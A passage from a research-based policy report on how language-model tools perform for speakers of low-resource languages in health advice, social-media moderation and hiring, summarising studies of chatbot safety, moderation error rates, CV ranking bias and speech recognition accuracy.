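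The participants were people who do small paid tasks online, and in India and Pakistan most were young men. They are probably better at using chatbots than most people in their countries. A model assigned the risk scores, no clinician reviewed them, and nobody checked whether users followed the advice or came to harm. The study also had no group from a rich country, so it does not show that people in these four countries got worse advice than Americans or Germans would have.

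The paper also does not show a language gap, because its safety results are not split by language. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, reports that about 69 per cent of conversations in the Indian health and wellness group were in English. In Nigeria, English accounted for at least 85 per cent of conversations of every type. Many of the dangerous answers must therefore have been in English. It should be possible to split the safety scores by language, but only roughly, because the software often misidentified Hindi and Urdu written in Roman letters.

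### Trials with supervised chatbots

People also get health advice from chatbots built for the purpose. MATRI, an assistant for pregnant women and new mothers in India, works on WhatsApp in English, Hindi and Assamese. It first checks each message for signs of danger and, if it finds any, sends advice written by experts. Otherwise it retrieves passages from Indian health guidelines, and a language model writes an answer based on them. A second check can replace that answer with advice to seek care.

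*MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested the system's danger checks on 150 questions each in English, Hindi and Assamese. Across the three languages, the system missed 31 of 270 cases that needed care the same day or sooner. Of the roughly 45 most urgent cases in each language, it missed none in English, one in Hindi and three in Assamese. In another five urgent cases in English, six in Hindi and three in Assamese, it told the woman to seek care that day rather than immediately. It therefore recognised immediate emergencies about equally well in all three languages, though the numbers are small. In early versions, however, the expert-written warnings existed only in English. The team concluded that MATRI needed local versions before it went into use.

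From February 2026, the service that runs MATRI randomly assigned about 30,000 users to either MATRI or an older question-answering system. Over two weeks, 21.4 per cent of the MATRI group and 20.2 per cent of the other group sent at least one real question or comment. Across everyone assigned, the MATRI group averaged 1.14 such messages per person and the other group 0.73. MATRI users also wrote more about symptoms, which gives the system more chances both to help and to make mistakes.

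The trial is good evidence that women found MATRI more worth talking to than the system it replaced, but Jha and colleagues make clear that it is not evidence of better knowledge, behaviour or health. They do not report the results separately for Hindi and Assamese, so it is unknown whether speakers of both languages benefited.

Other evidence of benefit is weaker. Girl Effect's *AI ML Whitepaper* describes a chatbot on sexual health and mental wellbeing that more than 23,000 people used in South Africa in 2025. The charity says tests against a control group demonstrated "significant value", but it was assessing its own product. *Designing conversational intelligence*, a review of 15 studies of chatbots for pregnancy and newborn care, found average acceptability scores of 85 to 94 per cent. These scores do not show that the advice was good, because people can be satisfied with a wrong answer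 if it is clear and kind.

Supervision probably makes health chatbots safer, but it is hard to provide for large numbers of people. During a small trial of a menstrual-health chatbot described in *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), researchers continually read the conversations and corrected the material the chatbot relied on. They considered this work essential for safety but acknowledged that it limited how far the service could grow. In Rwanda, Rutunda and colleagues paid experts $9.17 to assess each answer. Even at a tenth of that price, checking one answer per working day for each of the country's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost more than $13 million a year, many times the cost of generating the answers.

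Supervisors also need a system that works in its users' language. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on a tablet without an internet connection. Its developers have tested it only in English, although its intended users work in Swahili. They say they need a Swahili version, a review by clinicians and a study with midwives, among other things, before putting it into use.

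## Automated moderation of posts

When someone comments on a Facebook post, a language model may determine whether anyone else sees the comment. Unlike a person who gets her news from a chatbot, the commenter hasn't asked the model for anything.

### From post to decision

Social media companies used to train a separate classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, for each language and each type of harmful post. By 2023 many had switched to fine-tuning a general language model, according to Nicholas and Bhatia's *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*. With a multilingual model, a company can cover dozens of languages at once, including some in which it has hardly any labelled posts.

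The model gives each post a score for how likely it is to break a rule. *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) describes how Facebook treats posts that may promote terrorism. Posts with high scores go to specialised human reviewers first. If the system's confidence level is high enough, Facebook removes the post or shows it to fewer people without waiting for a reviewer. TikTok moderators told Elswah that only humans review posts by users with hundreds of thousands of followers, so automated errors on TikTok affect users with fewer followers.

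Such a system can remove a harmless post, which is a wrongful removal, or leave up a threat or abuse, which is a miss. If *s* is a post's score and *t* is the threshold for removal, the two error rates are:

$$\text{wrongful removals} = P(s \ge t \mid \text{harmless}), \qquad \text{misses} = P(s < t \mid \text{abusive})$$

Raising the threshold reduces wrongful removals but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse.

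### One threshold in two languages

Suppose a platform tests its model on English posts and decides to remove every post that scores 65 or more out of 100. Harmless English posts score 30 on average and abusive ones 80. The model separates the two less well in a low-resource language, where harmless posts average 40 and abusive ones 65. The scores in each of these four groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. Each language has 10,000 posts, of which 100 are abusive. All these numbers are invented.

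| Language | Threshold | Harmless posts removed (of 9,900) | Abusive posts missed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65 | 97 | 16 |
| Low-resource language | 65 | 473 | 50 |
| Low-resource language | 75 | 97 | 75 |
| Low-resource language | 50 | 2,500 | 16 |

With the same threshold, the platform removes almost five times as many harmless posts in the low-resource language as in English and misses three times as much abuse. Just over half of the posts it removes in English are harmless, compared with nine in ten in the low-resource language.

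A separate threshold for the low-resource language can bring one error rate down to the English level, but only by raising the other. To reduce both, the developer has to make the model better at telling abusive posts from harmless ones. Nicholas and Bhatia cite a 2022 study in which multilingual models detected hate speech in some languages no better than random guessing, though those models are now old.

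### Words that depend on context

Abuse is hard to detect when the words look harmless. Nicholas and Bhatia give the example of "Bangladeshi Muslim", a neutral phrase in many languages but coded hate speech in Assamese, where it casts Muslims from the Indian state of Assam as foreigners. This idea is closely tied to the Indian government's repatriation efforts. A multilingual model may connect Assamese with Bengali, where the phrase is an ordinary description, and give it a low score for abuse.

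If the platform banned the phrase, it would make the opposite error and remove news reports about Bangladesh and posts by Assamese Muslims objecting to the label. To judge a post correctly, the model would need to learn from Assamese text how people use the phrase. Nicholas and Bhatia imagined this case and did not test a classifier on it.

Google's researchers found an error in Perspective, the company's tool for detecting toxic comments. It flagged tweets containing the Italian word "sfiga", which means bad luck, as hate speech. Only three of its training examples contained that string of letters, and two were labelled as hate speech because of "sfigati", an insult meaning "losers". This happened in Italian, which has plenty of digital text. Such errors are probably more common in languages with fewer labelled posts, and harder to notice if nobody on the team reads the language.

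A word's meaning can also vary between countries that share a language. In Swahili (Kiswahili), "shoga" can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean "gay" in Kenya (Elswah, 2024, *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media*). A classifier trained mostly on Kenyan posts might therefore misclassify a Tanzanian greeting as an insult.

Many people also write in ways that training text rarely covers. North Africans often write Arabic in Latin letters and numerals, known as Arabizi, and may switch between Arabic and French in one sentence. Tamil speakers attach Tamil to an English word when they write "super-a-irukku" to say something is great, but much of the Tamil text available for training comes from formal sources such as government documents and classical literature. Young Kenyans use Sheng, a fast-changing variety of Swahili that picks up new words from songs and memes.

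Some unusual spelling is deliberate. Tamil speakers told researchers that people put asterisks in insults or reverse the letters to get them past filters. Others use the same tricks to protect harmless posts they fear a platform will remove. A classifier that treats odd spelling as suspicious will therefore flag some abusers, but also people trying to avoid wrongful removal and people who have no Tamil keyboard.

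### Four case studies

*Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua, a group of Indigenous languages of the Andes. For this CDT study, conducted from 2024 to 2025, researchers surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries and interviewed 69 people, including moderators, company staff and people who post regularly. They also held five focus groups in North Africa and discussions with 39 language-technology specialists.

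| Language | Countries | People surveyed | Had a post removed or restricted (%) | Worried about hate speech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | India, Sri Lanka | 147 | 57.8 | 82.3 |
| Quechua | Peru, Ecuador, Bolivia | 161 | 42.2 | 76.9 |
| Maghrebi Arabic | Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia | 111 | 41.4 | 77 |
| Swahili | Kenya, Tanzania | 143 | 22.4 | 75.5 |

Local digital-rights groups helped distribute the survey, so it probably over-represents people who are politically active online. The removal figures also include posts that broke the rules. Of the 83 Tamil respondents who gave a reason for a removal, 12 said they had violated the platform's standards. The survey had no English-speaking comparison group, so the table does not show that these users fared worse than Americans.

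A Tamil journalist interviewed for *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media* (Bhatia and Elswah, 2025) had experienced both errors. She said that platforms found no violation when she reported death threats in Tamil, but took down a screenshot she posted of the abuse she had received. She also said that platforms sometimes removed sexist slurs in Tamil, but never slurs about caste.

Quechua speakers mostly described posts that automated moderation failed to catch. Some deliberately posted in Quechua what they expected a platform to remove in Spanish. The 42.2 per cent who had content removed include people who post in Spanish, some of them exclusively, so that figure does not necessarily contradict these accounts.

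### What caused the errors

The case studies rely on what people experienced and believed, and do not measure how often any model was wrong. The best evidence that language models were in use comes from the Quechua study, which found that companies had adopted them for both Quechua and Spanish. One company representative said that they sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. Many specialists were surprised because they did not think the technology was ready for Quechua. Their doubts are reasonable, but they had no access to the companies' results.

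A researcher at a social media company told Elswah that many models trained on Moroccan or Algerian Arabic performed worse than those trained on Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. The account includes no figures. Users in North Africa also noticed that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allah Akbar" ("God is the greatest"), a phrase people use in prayer and to express joy. A poorly trained model could cause this, but so could a list of banned words, which platforms also use.

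Companies had been slow to automate moderation in Tamil, so many of the moderation errors in that language may have come from people. Moderators sometimes saw only a machine translation into English and did not know which language the post was written in. A moderator working from a bad translation can wrongly remove a post or wrongly leave it up, even if no classifier has scored it.

Moderators also had little time and often lacked local knowledge. Some had to review 700 to 1,000 posts a day. Companies assigned Tunisian moderators to posts from the Gulf, and mostly Kenyans to Swahili posts from the whole region. In other cases the rules were the problem. Tamil users said that some platforms did not list caste as a protected characteristic, so even a perfect classifier enforcing those rules would have left caste abuse online.

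Most users suspected censorship. Of the 83 Tamil respondents, 55 thought the platform wanted to silence their opinion, and only one thought it did not understand their language. The suspicion has some basis, since governments do ask platforms to remove posts. But users cannot see how a platform reached its decision, so their answers do not rule out that it misunderstood their language.

*Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) is also based on interviews, with 22 AI experts working on the same four languages. Measuring what share of the errors comes from the models would require native speakers to label a random sample of posts in each language and compare their labels with the models' scores, which only the companies have.

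### Why platforms automate

The best argument for automated moderation is the harm done in Myanmar without it. According to ICT4Peace's *Social Media Democracy and Conflict in South Asia* (2025), Facebook had two Burmese-speaking moderators for more than 20 million users when anti-Rohingya posts contributed to the 2017 genocide there. If each checked 1,000 posts a day, together they could check about one post a day for every 10,000 users.

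In a similar case from Sri Lanka, a policy lead at an American social media company told Bhatia and Elswah that the company had no classifiers in Tamil or Sinhala at the time of the 2019 Easter Sunday attacks, and that hate speech went unchecked. The company later deployed a classifier that, according to the policy lead, contained the hate speech. This is a single anonymous account, but it suggests that even an imperfect classifier can be much better than none.

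Automation can also make better use of a small team. Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day in the example's low-resource language. Reading them all would take 1,000 to 1,400 moderators at the pace CDT describes. If the model flagged posts scoring 65 or more for review, 53 to 75 moderators could check them. Moderators who knew the language could prevent most of the wrongful removals, but they would never see the half of abusive posts that scored below 65. Lowering the miss rate to the English level would require checking about five times as many posts.

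Automation also spares people some harmful work. Moderators in North Africa described anxiety, depression and insomnia after months of watching disturbing videos for $400 to $600 a month. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform with about three million users, relies mainly on human moderators, who each review posts from their own country. Elswah and colleagues doubt that this approach would work for a much larger company.

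The objection to automation is that both kinds of error harm the same speakers. In the worked example, people writing in the low-resource language have more harmless posts removed and also see more abuse, so a platform cannot justify the extra removals by saying they protect these users better. The objection is strongest when a model removes posts by itself, and weaker when it only sets the order in which a moderator reads them. Laws with short deadlines for removing illegal posts push companies towards automatic removal, which is one reason Nicholas and Bhatia oppose requiring platforms to use language models.

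### What platforms disclose and what changed in 2025

Companies have more often published how many languages their moderation systems cover than how well those systems work in each language. Meta said in 2021 that its XLM-R model could detect harmful posts in all 100 languages it was trained on. Google's Perspective covered 18 languages by 2023, and the dating app Bumble covered at least 15. These counts are too old to show what the companies use now. They also don't measure error rates, so a company could count Amharic as covered even if its model missed most abuse in Amharic posts.

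Companies never announced some tools. The policy lead who described the Sri Lankan classifier said companies were very secretive about it because they did not want outsiders to know they had such capabilities. In June 2025, Elswah and colleagues were still urging platforms to tell users whether a person or a program had moderated their post, and whether the program was trained on the post's language. Without this information, a Tamil speaker who appeals a removal cannot tell whether to object to the rule or to argue that the program misclassified her post.

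In January 2025 Meta announced changes to its rules on hateful conduct and said it would rely more on user reports and less on searching for violations itself. This should reduce wrongful removals by classifiers, but it leaves more abuse online unless people report it and the company responds. In the Tamil survey, about 63 per cent of those who had reported a post said the platform had not removed it. In the Swahili survey, about 46 per cent said the platform had acted.

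A personal contact at a platform can be more effective than the official reporting channel. A Tanzanian woman told Elswah that she had repeatedly reported a Facebook account impersonating a relative. After a month she emailed someone she knew at Meta, and the account was removed in under two hours. Reports can also cause wrongful removals, because groups of users sometimes report a page together until the platform deletes it.

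It is too early to say how much harm Meta's change has done. Tech Policy Press' *India's Hate Speech Crisis and the Myth of Neutral Platforms* connects it with a rise in hate speech at public events in India. Monitors counted 1,319 such events in 2025, 13 per cent more than in 2024 and 97 per cent more than in 2023. These figures imply that about three quarters of the increase since 2023 came before the change could have had any effect. Videos of 942 of the events first appeared on Facebook, but the count does not show how many Facebook removed or how its decisions varied by language.

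## Hiring and access to work

In 2023 Nicholas and Bhatia wrote that vendors of CV scanners "soon may" adopt language models. Vendors now sell programs that cover most of the hiring process. *InCruiter Launches AI-Driven Hiring Workflow Automation Platform*, a company press release in India Gazette, describes a product that compares CVs with the job requirements, phones the candidates it shortlists and continues on WhatsApp if they miss the call. It then interviews them and writes a report for the employer. Hunar.AI advertises a voice program for frontline jobs that "calls every applicant in their language" (*AI HRs for frontline workforce management*). These sales claims show that such products are on the market, but not how well they work.

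Suppose a Bhojpuri-speaking electrician from Bihar, in northern India, looks for work in Chennai, in the south. His language can count against him at five points:

1. A job site fails to connect his description of his work with a vacancy written in English, so he never sees it.
2. A program that sorts his CV into fields leaves out one of his jobs.
3. A ranking model places him lower because of the languages he lists.
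4. A voice program mishears his answers.
5. A scoring model rates his way of speaking as a lack of ability.

There is little evidence on the first point. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of India's gig economy, reports that many workers abandon complicated recruitment platforms, but it attributes this to low digital literacy rather than language. Some companies offer video job descriptions and speech-to-text for people who have difficulty reading. Digital recruitment can cut the time from application to first shift from several days to a few hours, and it spares applicants from losing a day's wages to attend an interview. The electrician therefore has a good deal to gain from a program that works well in his language.

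### Reading the CV

Before a program can compare candidates, it usually has to parse their CVs, which means extracting the text and sorting it into fields such as employer, job title and dates. If it assigns five years of experience to the wrong job, a qualified candidate may look unqualified to the employer.

*Beyond Human Labels* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on ResumeBench, a set of 2,500 invented CVs in English, Chinese, German, French and Spanish. GPT-4o returned a usable file for 99 per cent of the CVs but on average reproduced only about 60 per cent of the expected field names at each level of the file. Smaller models sometimes merged the duties of two jobs or left out the description of one job.

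English CVs did best in the four models compared by language. German also did fairly well, French and Spanish came in between, and Chinese CVs often lost their structure. The paper's chart rescales the scores to a fixed range, so it shows the order of the languages better than the size of the gaps between them.

The models also parsed CVs better when the instructions were in English, even when the CV was in another language. An employer or vendor can easily use English instructions, because the applicant never sees them.

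Testing on invented CVs probably makes parsing look easier than it is. On a mixed set, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters matched 88 per cent of the field names in invented CVs and 79 per cent in real ones found online.

Understanding a CV is harder for a language model than sorting it. *JobResQA* (Carrino, Estrella and colleagues, 2026) tested nine downloadable models on 581 questions of the kind recruiters ask, such as whether a candidate meets the basic educational requirements. Each question was about an invented CV and a job advert, in English, Spanish, Italian, German or Chinese. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with human annotators' answers.

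All nine models did best in English, but scores in the other languages followed no clear order. Llama 3.3 scored 0.73 in English, 0.70 in Italian and 0.47 in German. The slightly older Llama 3.1 of the same size scored 0.72 in English, 0.43 in Italian and 0.64 in German. A shortage of Italian or German text cannot explain why the two models scored low in different languages. They may have lost points for sometimes answering in the wrong language, which the judge checked for.

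Neither test includes a low-resource language, nor does *EHR-Bench* (2026), a newer set of recruitment tests in Chinese. These results make it likely that CVs in Amharic or Hausa would fare worse than English ones, but they don't show by how much. Many applicants in Ethiopia and Nigeria write their CVs in English, which avoids the parsing problem but not the problem described next.

### Ranking equal candidates in Singapore

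Researchers can test whether a model treats equally qualified people differently by changing one part of a CV and keeping the rest the same. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 job adverts from Singapore, excluding any that asked for a particular language or ethnicity. A model wrote one neutral CV in English for each job. The researchers then added a short section listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies.

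They wrote five versions of this section for each of eight groups: men and women with markers associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or White candidates. A Malay man might list Malay and the martial art silat, for example, and an Indian woman might list Tamil and classical dance. Each job therefore had 40 altered CVs and one neutral one, for a total of 4,100 CVs across all jobs. No CV contained a name.

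Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the CVs in two ways. First, they compared each altered CV with the neutral one for the same job, in both orders. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so a model that ignored the added section would give every group 50 per cent. The table shows the averages when models gave no reasons for their choices.

| Jobs | Chinese (%) | White (%) | Malay (%) | Indian (%) |
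|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly held by men | 59.2 | 58.1 | 56.2 | 55.6 |
| Mostly held by women | 63.8 | 61.2 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Mixed | 64.8 | 60.8 | 59.3 | 58.0 |

Every group scored above 50 per cent, so the added section helped all of them, but it helped the Chinese group most. Malay and Indian candidates would therefore lose out when competing with Chinese candidates, even though mentioning Tamil did not make a CV worse than leaving the section out.

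In the second test, the models scored each CV from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group had at least one CV with the top score for its job. Since the qualifications were identical, every group should have had a top-scoring CV for every job. On average, groups had one for only about 30 per cent of jobs, and the gap between the best and worst groups averaged about 6 percentage points. Most of the inconsistency therefore had nothing to do with ethnicity or gender, and small, arbitrary differences in score often decided which CV came top.

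*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found that models used to rank applicants reacted to signs of race and gender, but could react just as strongly to unrelated changes. This doesn't make the results fair to the people who lose out, but it suggests that a ranking will still be unreliable after a developer removes every ethnic marker.

Robotics clubs and team sports may suggest useful skills, so Tan and colleagues ran a further test that added only the line listing languages to the CV. They used four smaller models and 98 of the jobs, and the Chinese version won most often in all four models. The gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 percentage points in a Mistral model to 13.3 in GPT-5 mini, where the Chinese version beat the neutral CV 89.0 per cent of the time. The number of languages alone doesn't explain this result, because the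 White versions listed three and most of the Chinese versions only two.

Tan and colleagues treat languages as irrelevant because no advert required a particular language, but this is debatable. About three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so an employer might reasonably prefer a waiter or customer service manager who speaks Mandarin even if the advert doesn't ask for it, though this preference is harder to defend for a software engineer.

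The languages listed on an anonymised CV can also reveal the applicant's ethnicity. Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages alone, scoring 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 when the CV had no added section. Deleting only the languages would probably do little to hide ethnicity, since volunteering at a mosque or temple would still be listed. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce the gaps.

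All the CVs were in English, so the models' weaknesses in Malay or Tamil did not affect the results. The models reacted to the mention of a language, so this disadvantage could persist even if they worked equally well in every language. Tan and colleagues caution that the results measure models' sensitivity to deliberately obvious markers, not rates of discrimination in real hiring.

**Names in other scripts.** A tool that treats names fairly in English may treat them unfairly in another language. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI*, collected 900,000 judgements of competence and warmth from GPT and DeepSeek models. They used 45,000 variations of names from nine ethnic groups and gave the instructions in English, Chinese or Thai.

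DeepSeek consistently ranked Chinese names first for competence at mathematics and White, Hispanic and Black names last. Writing the same names in Chinese or Thai characters instead of Latin letters changed GPT's ranking, and sometimes almost reversed it. The models weren't choosing employees, and none of the three languages is low-resource. The result is still a good reason for an employer in Bangkok not to rely on an audit done in English.

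### Speaking to a voice recruiter

A manual worker may never write a CV. Some companies that hire Indian gig workers are trying AI interviews that assess candidates' behaviour and score them. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* calls the early results promising but says questions about accuracy remain.

Many voice programs first turn speech into text, and a language model then works from the transcript. Researchers measure transcription with the word error rate, which compares the transcript with what the person said:

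$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{wrong words} + \text{missing words} + \text{added words}}{\text{words spoken}}$$

The rate can exceed 100 per cent if the program adds many words that nobody said.

The largest relevant test used everyday phone conversations, not job interviews. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) collected 536 hours of speech from more than 36,000 people in 15 Indian languages and ran it through 14 speech recognition systems. It accepted different spellings of the same word, so the error rates below mostly reflect misrecognised words. An error rate above 20 per cent is often considered too high for practical use.

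| Language | Sarvam Audio (%) | Gemini 3 Pro (%) | Indic Conformer (%) | GPT-4o Transcribe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 5.0 | 6.0 | 8.2 | 33.9 |
| Bengali | 6.1 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 44.9 |
| Tamil | 14.2 | 15.7 | 19.9 | 64.2 |
| Odia | 14.0 | 20.9 | 14.4 | 72.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 20.9 | 18.4 | 35.4 | 49.0 |
| Maithili | 24.8 | 25.6 | 24.7 | 60.4 |

Sarvam Audio, the best system overall, would make about 15 errors transcribing a 300-word answer in Hindi and 74 in Maithili, a language of Bihar and Nepal. Part of the gap between Hindi and Tamil may come from counting errors by word. Tamil words tend to be longer and carry more meaning, and one misheard ending makes the whole word count as an error. This affects Bhojpuri and Maithili less because their structure is closer to Hindi's.

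The employer's choice of system makes an even larger difference. Gemini 3 Pro transcribed Bhojpuri much more accurately than GPT-4o Transcribe transcribed Hindi. Several systems that did well in Hindi made four or five times as many errors in Bhojpuri, so an employer who tested a system only in Hindi might not notice the problem.

People who move for work can face much higher error rates. Systems made errors in 55 to 65 per cent of the words said by Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu. Chhattisgarhi is a language of central India, and Tamil Nadu is the southern state whose capital is Chennai. The electrician in the example might have a similar problem, but Bhogale and colleagues give no figure for Bhojpuri speakers in Tamil Nadu.

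Short answers and unclear audio would make errors more common in phone screening. Many screening questions invite answers of a word or two, and Amazon's system got 18.7 per cent of words wrong in clips shorter than two seconds, compared with 10.5 per cent in clips longer than five seconds. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate rose from 13.4 per cent on the clearest quarter of the recordings to 23.4 per cent on the least clear quarter, so a cheap phone or a weak connection could count against an applicant. Differences by income were small, and richer speakers had slightly higher error rates, perhaps because they mix languages more.

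A high error rate does not necessarily keep someone from getting a job. A model can often work out the meaning of a sentence with a few wrong words, and a program that asks "Did you say two years?" can correct its mistakes. But some errors matter more than others. If the program misses "not" in "I have not worked with high voltage", it reverses the answer, and it may misspell the name of an employer that the recruiter wants to call. The study covers only India, so it does not show how voice recruiters perform in languages such as Swahili or Quechua.

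### Scoring interviews from India and Britain

Even an accurate transcript may receive a low score because of how the person speaks. *Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) compared recorded interviews of 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the United Kingdom and Ireland. Everyone answered five general questions in English, such as "Tell me about yourself", for up to five minutes each. A speech recognition program transcribed the answers.

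The researchers replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders. They then told GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash to act as recruiters and rate each transcript from 1 to 5 for hireability, positive impression, self-promotion and storytelling. Technical problems reduced the set to 99 Indian and 95 British transcripts.

The Indian transcripts scored lower than the British ones, with median scores ranging from 2 to 2.75, compared with 2.75 to 3.25. The differences were statistically significant on all four qualities for GPT-4o and on all except self-promotion for Gemini. Judging by the paper's test statistics, GPT-4o rated a randomly chosen Indian transcript more hireable than a randomly chosen British one about 24 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. With no gap between the groups, the figure would be 50 per cent.

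Removing identities therefore did not make the scores equal. Rao and colleagues did not score a version with the identities left in, so it is unknown whether removing them reduced the gap.

The researchers next tested whether features of the language explained why British transcripts scored higher. For each transcript, they measured the variety of words, sentence length, readability, and the use of cautious or confident words such as "perhaps" and "clearly". After they adjusted for these, British transcripts still scored higher by 0.44 points for hireability, 0.49 for positive impression, 0.28 for self-promotion and 0.83 for storytelling. The models gave lower scores to long sentences and, oddly, to text that was easy to read. Sentence length and readability are so closely related that their separate effects are uncertain.

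The remaining gap may have causes other than bias. All the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23 at the researchers' university, while half of the British group were 30 or older. Older people have more work experience to tell stories about, and the gap was largest for storytelling. The adjustment also did not account for answer length, so the British participants may simply have said more.

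The British participants were also native English speakers, while the Indian participants reported professional fluency. The researchers checked 30 per cent of the transcripts and found that most errors involved names, which they had already replaced, but subtler errors in the Indian transcripts may have lowered those participants' scores. Most importantly, no human recruiters rated the same interviews, so nobody knows what scores the two groups deserved.

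To test for bias among Indian candidates, the researchers put names back into 50 of the Indian transcripts. They made eight versions of each transcript, one for every combination of gender (male or female), region (North or South Indian) and caste (upper or lower) that a name could suggest. GPT-4o scored all 400 versions. Region and caste had no significant effect on the scores. Gender had a small effect on hireability and positive impression, but this effect disappeared in a stricter comparison.

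This is mildly reassuring about caste, although 50 transcripts could miss a small effect and real interviews contain other clues, such as a home village or a parent's occupation. It does not show whether the model scored candidates differently for being Indian, because no transcript was given a British name for comparison.

The study is good evidence that a scoring model can produce a large gap between two groups that both speak fluent English. Its participants were real job seekers, but no job was at stake. It also provides little evidence about people who would be interviewed in Bhojpuri or Hausa, whose answers a program would have to transcribe and perhaps translate before scoring them.

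### How a small gap becomes a missed interview

Employers invite only the highest-scoring applicants, so a modest difference in average scores can exclude many people. The impact ratio measures this:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the disadvantaged group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

Suppose Hindi and Bhojpuri speakers are equally qualified, but a voice program mishears the Bhojpuri speakers and lowers their scores by an average of 0.3 standard deviations. Scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. The employer sets the threshold so that the top 10 per cent of Hindi speakers get an interview, which puts it 1.28 standard deviations above their average. For Bhojpuri speakers the same threshold is 1.58 standard deviations above the average. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve below *z*, the share of Bhojpuri speakers invited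 is

$$1 - \Phi(1.28 + 0.3) = 1 - \Phi(1.58) \approx 0.057$$

5.7 per cent of Bhojpuri speakers get an interview, an impact ratio of 0.57. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the employer would invite 100 Hindi speakers and 57 Bhojpuri speakers, so 43 Bhojpuri speakers would miss an interview because of the program's errors. The table shows the results for other gaps and for a less selective employer.

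| Gap in standard deviations | Invited when the other group's rate is 10% | Impact ratio | Invited when the other group's rate is 50% | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.4% | 0.84 | 46.0% | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 5.7% | 0.57 | 38.2% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 3.7% | 0.37 | 30.9% | 0.62 |
| 1.0 | 1.1% | 0.11 | 15.9% | 0.32 |

The same gap does more harm when jobs are scarce and employers can be more selective. If the scores in *Invisible Filters* followed bell curves, GPT-4o's hireability gap would be about one standard deviation, as in the bottom row. A gap that large could greatly affect who gets hired, but it doesn't measure a language penalty, because the two groups also differed in age and experience.

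American regulators have long treated an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible disparate impact that needs a closer look. This rule of thumb is called the four-fifths rule. In the example with a 10 per cent selection rate, a gap of about an eighth of a standard deviation would be enough to push the ratio below 0.8.

Failing the four-fifths rule doesn't prove discrimination. If an employer invites five of 20 applicants from one group and three of 20 from another, the ratio of the invitation rates is 0.6, which fails the rule, but chance could easily account for the difference. A ratio of 0.85 passes, but with tens of thousands of applicants it could still reflect a real and serious disadvantage.

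The ratio can also reveal differences that are easy to miss in percentage points. In the Singapore study, Mistral Small gave the average group the top score for 67.2 per cent of jobs, with a gap of 8.5 points between the best and worst groups. For Qwen3 8B, the average was only 11.1 per cent and the gap was 3.6 points. If the best and worst groups were equally far from the average, the impact ratios would be about 0.88 for Mistral and 0.72 for Qwen, so only Qwen would fail the four-fifths rule, despite its smaller gap in points.

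Nobody can estimate the number of lost jobs from such ratios without knowing how employers use the scores. Most hiring audits use English text and invented candidates, so they show how bias could arise but don't measure how many people it has shut out. To count those people, researchers would need employers' records of applicants' languages, scores at each stage and hiring outcomes. Vendors rarely have an incentive to help. India Gazette repeats InCruiter's promise of "bias-free" assessments, but Rao and colleagues cite a 2020 review of commercial hiring tools that found such claims were often unsubstantiated.

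### Whether human recruiters do better

Human recruiters discriminate too. Rao and colleagues cite experiments in which employers treated otherwise identical CVs differently depending on whether the name sounded Black or White. In the Singapore study, people who saw the full CVs identified the intended ethnicity almost perfectly, so removing names would not stop a biased recruiter either.

The best comparison of human and AI interviewers is a trial with 70,000 applicants for real jobs, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Henkel, 2026). The trial randomly assigned each applicant to a human recruiter or an AI voice agent, and human recruiters then evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer. More of them also started work and stayed, and those hired were no less productive.

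The AI interviews were more consistent and drew out more useful information. Consistency should help applicants who might otherwise get a tired or careless interviewer. But people whom the program mishears may do worse even if applicants benefit on average. Because the trial tested AI only as an interviewer, its results support using a voice agent to collect answers for a person to assess, but provide little evidence about letting a model reject people.

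The comparison also depends on who would otherwise conduct the interview. A Bhojpuri-speaking recruiter would probably understand the electrician better than any system in the table. A recruiter in Chennai who speaks only Tamil and English might not understand him at all, in which case a program that gets four out of five words right would be an improvement.

A scoring model used by many employers can do more harm than a single recruiter, even if it is no more biased. Someone who loses out because of one recruiter's prejudice can apply elsewhere, but employers that use the same model may all reject the same person for the same reason.

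### Gains from AI at work

People who already have a job may also benefit unequally from AI. A bilingual clerk can use a model in English, where it is usually more accurate, while a colleague who speaks only Amharic cannot. Workers fluent in English will therefore probably gain more, but this is an inference from how models perform, not from measurements of workers' output or pay.

A worker who writes English poorly may gain a great deal from a program that drafts a letter or CV for her, while a fluent colleague saves only a few minutes. However, Rao and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Indians who used an AI writing assistant gradually adopted more Western styles and lost some local nuance in their writing.

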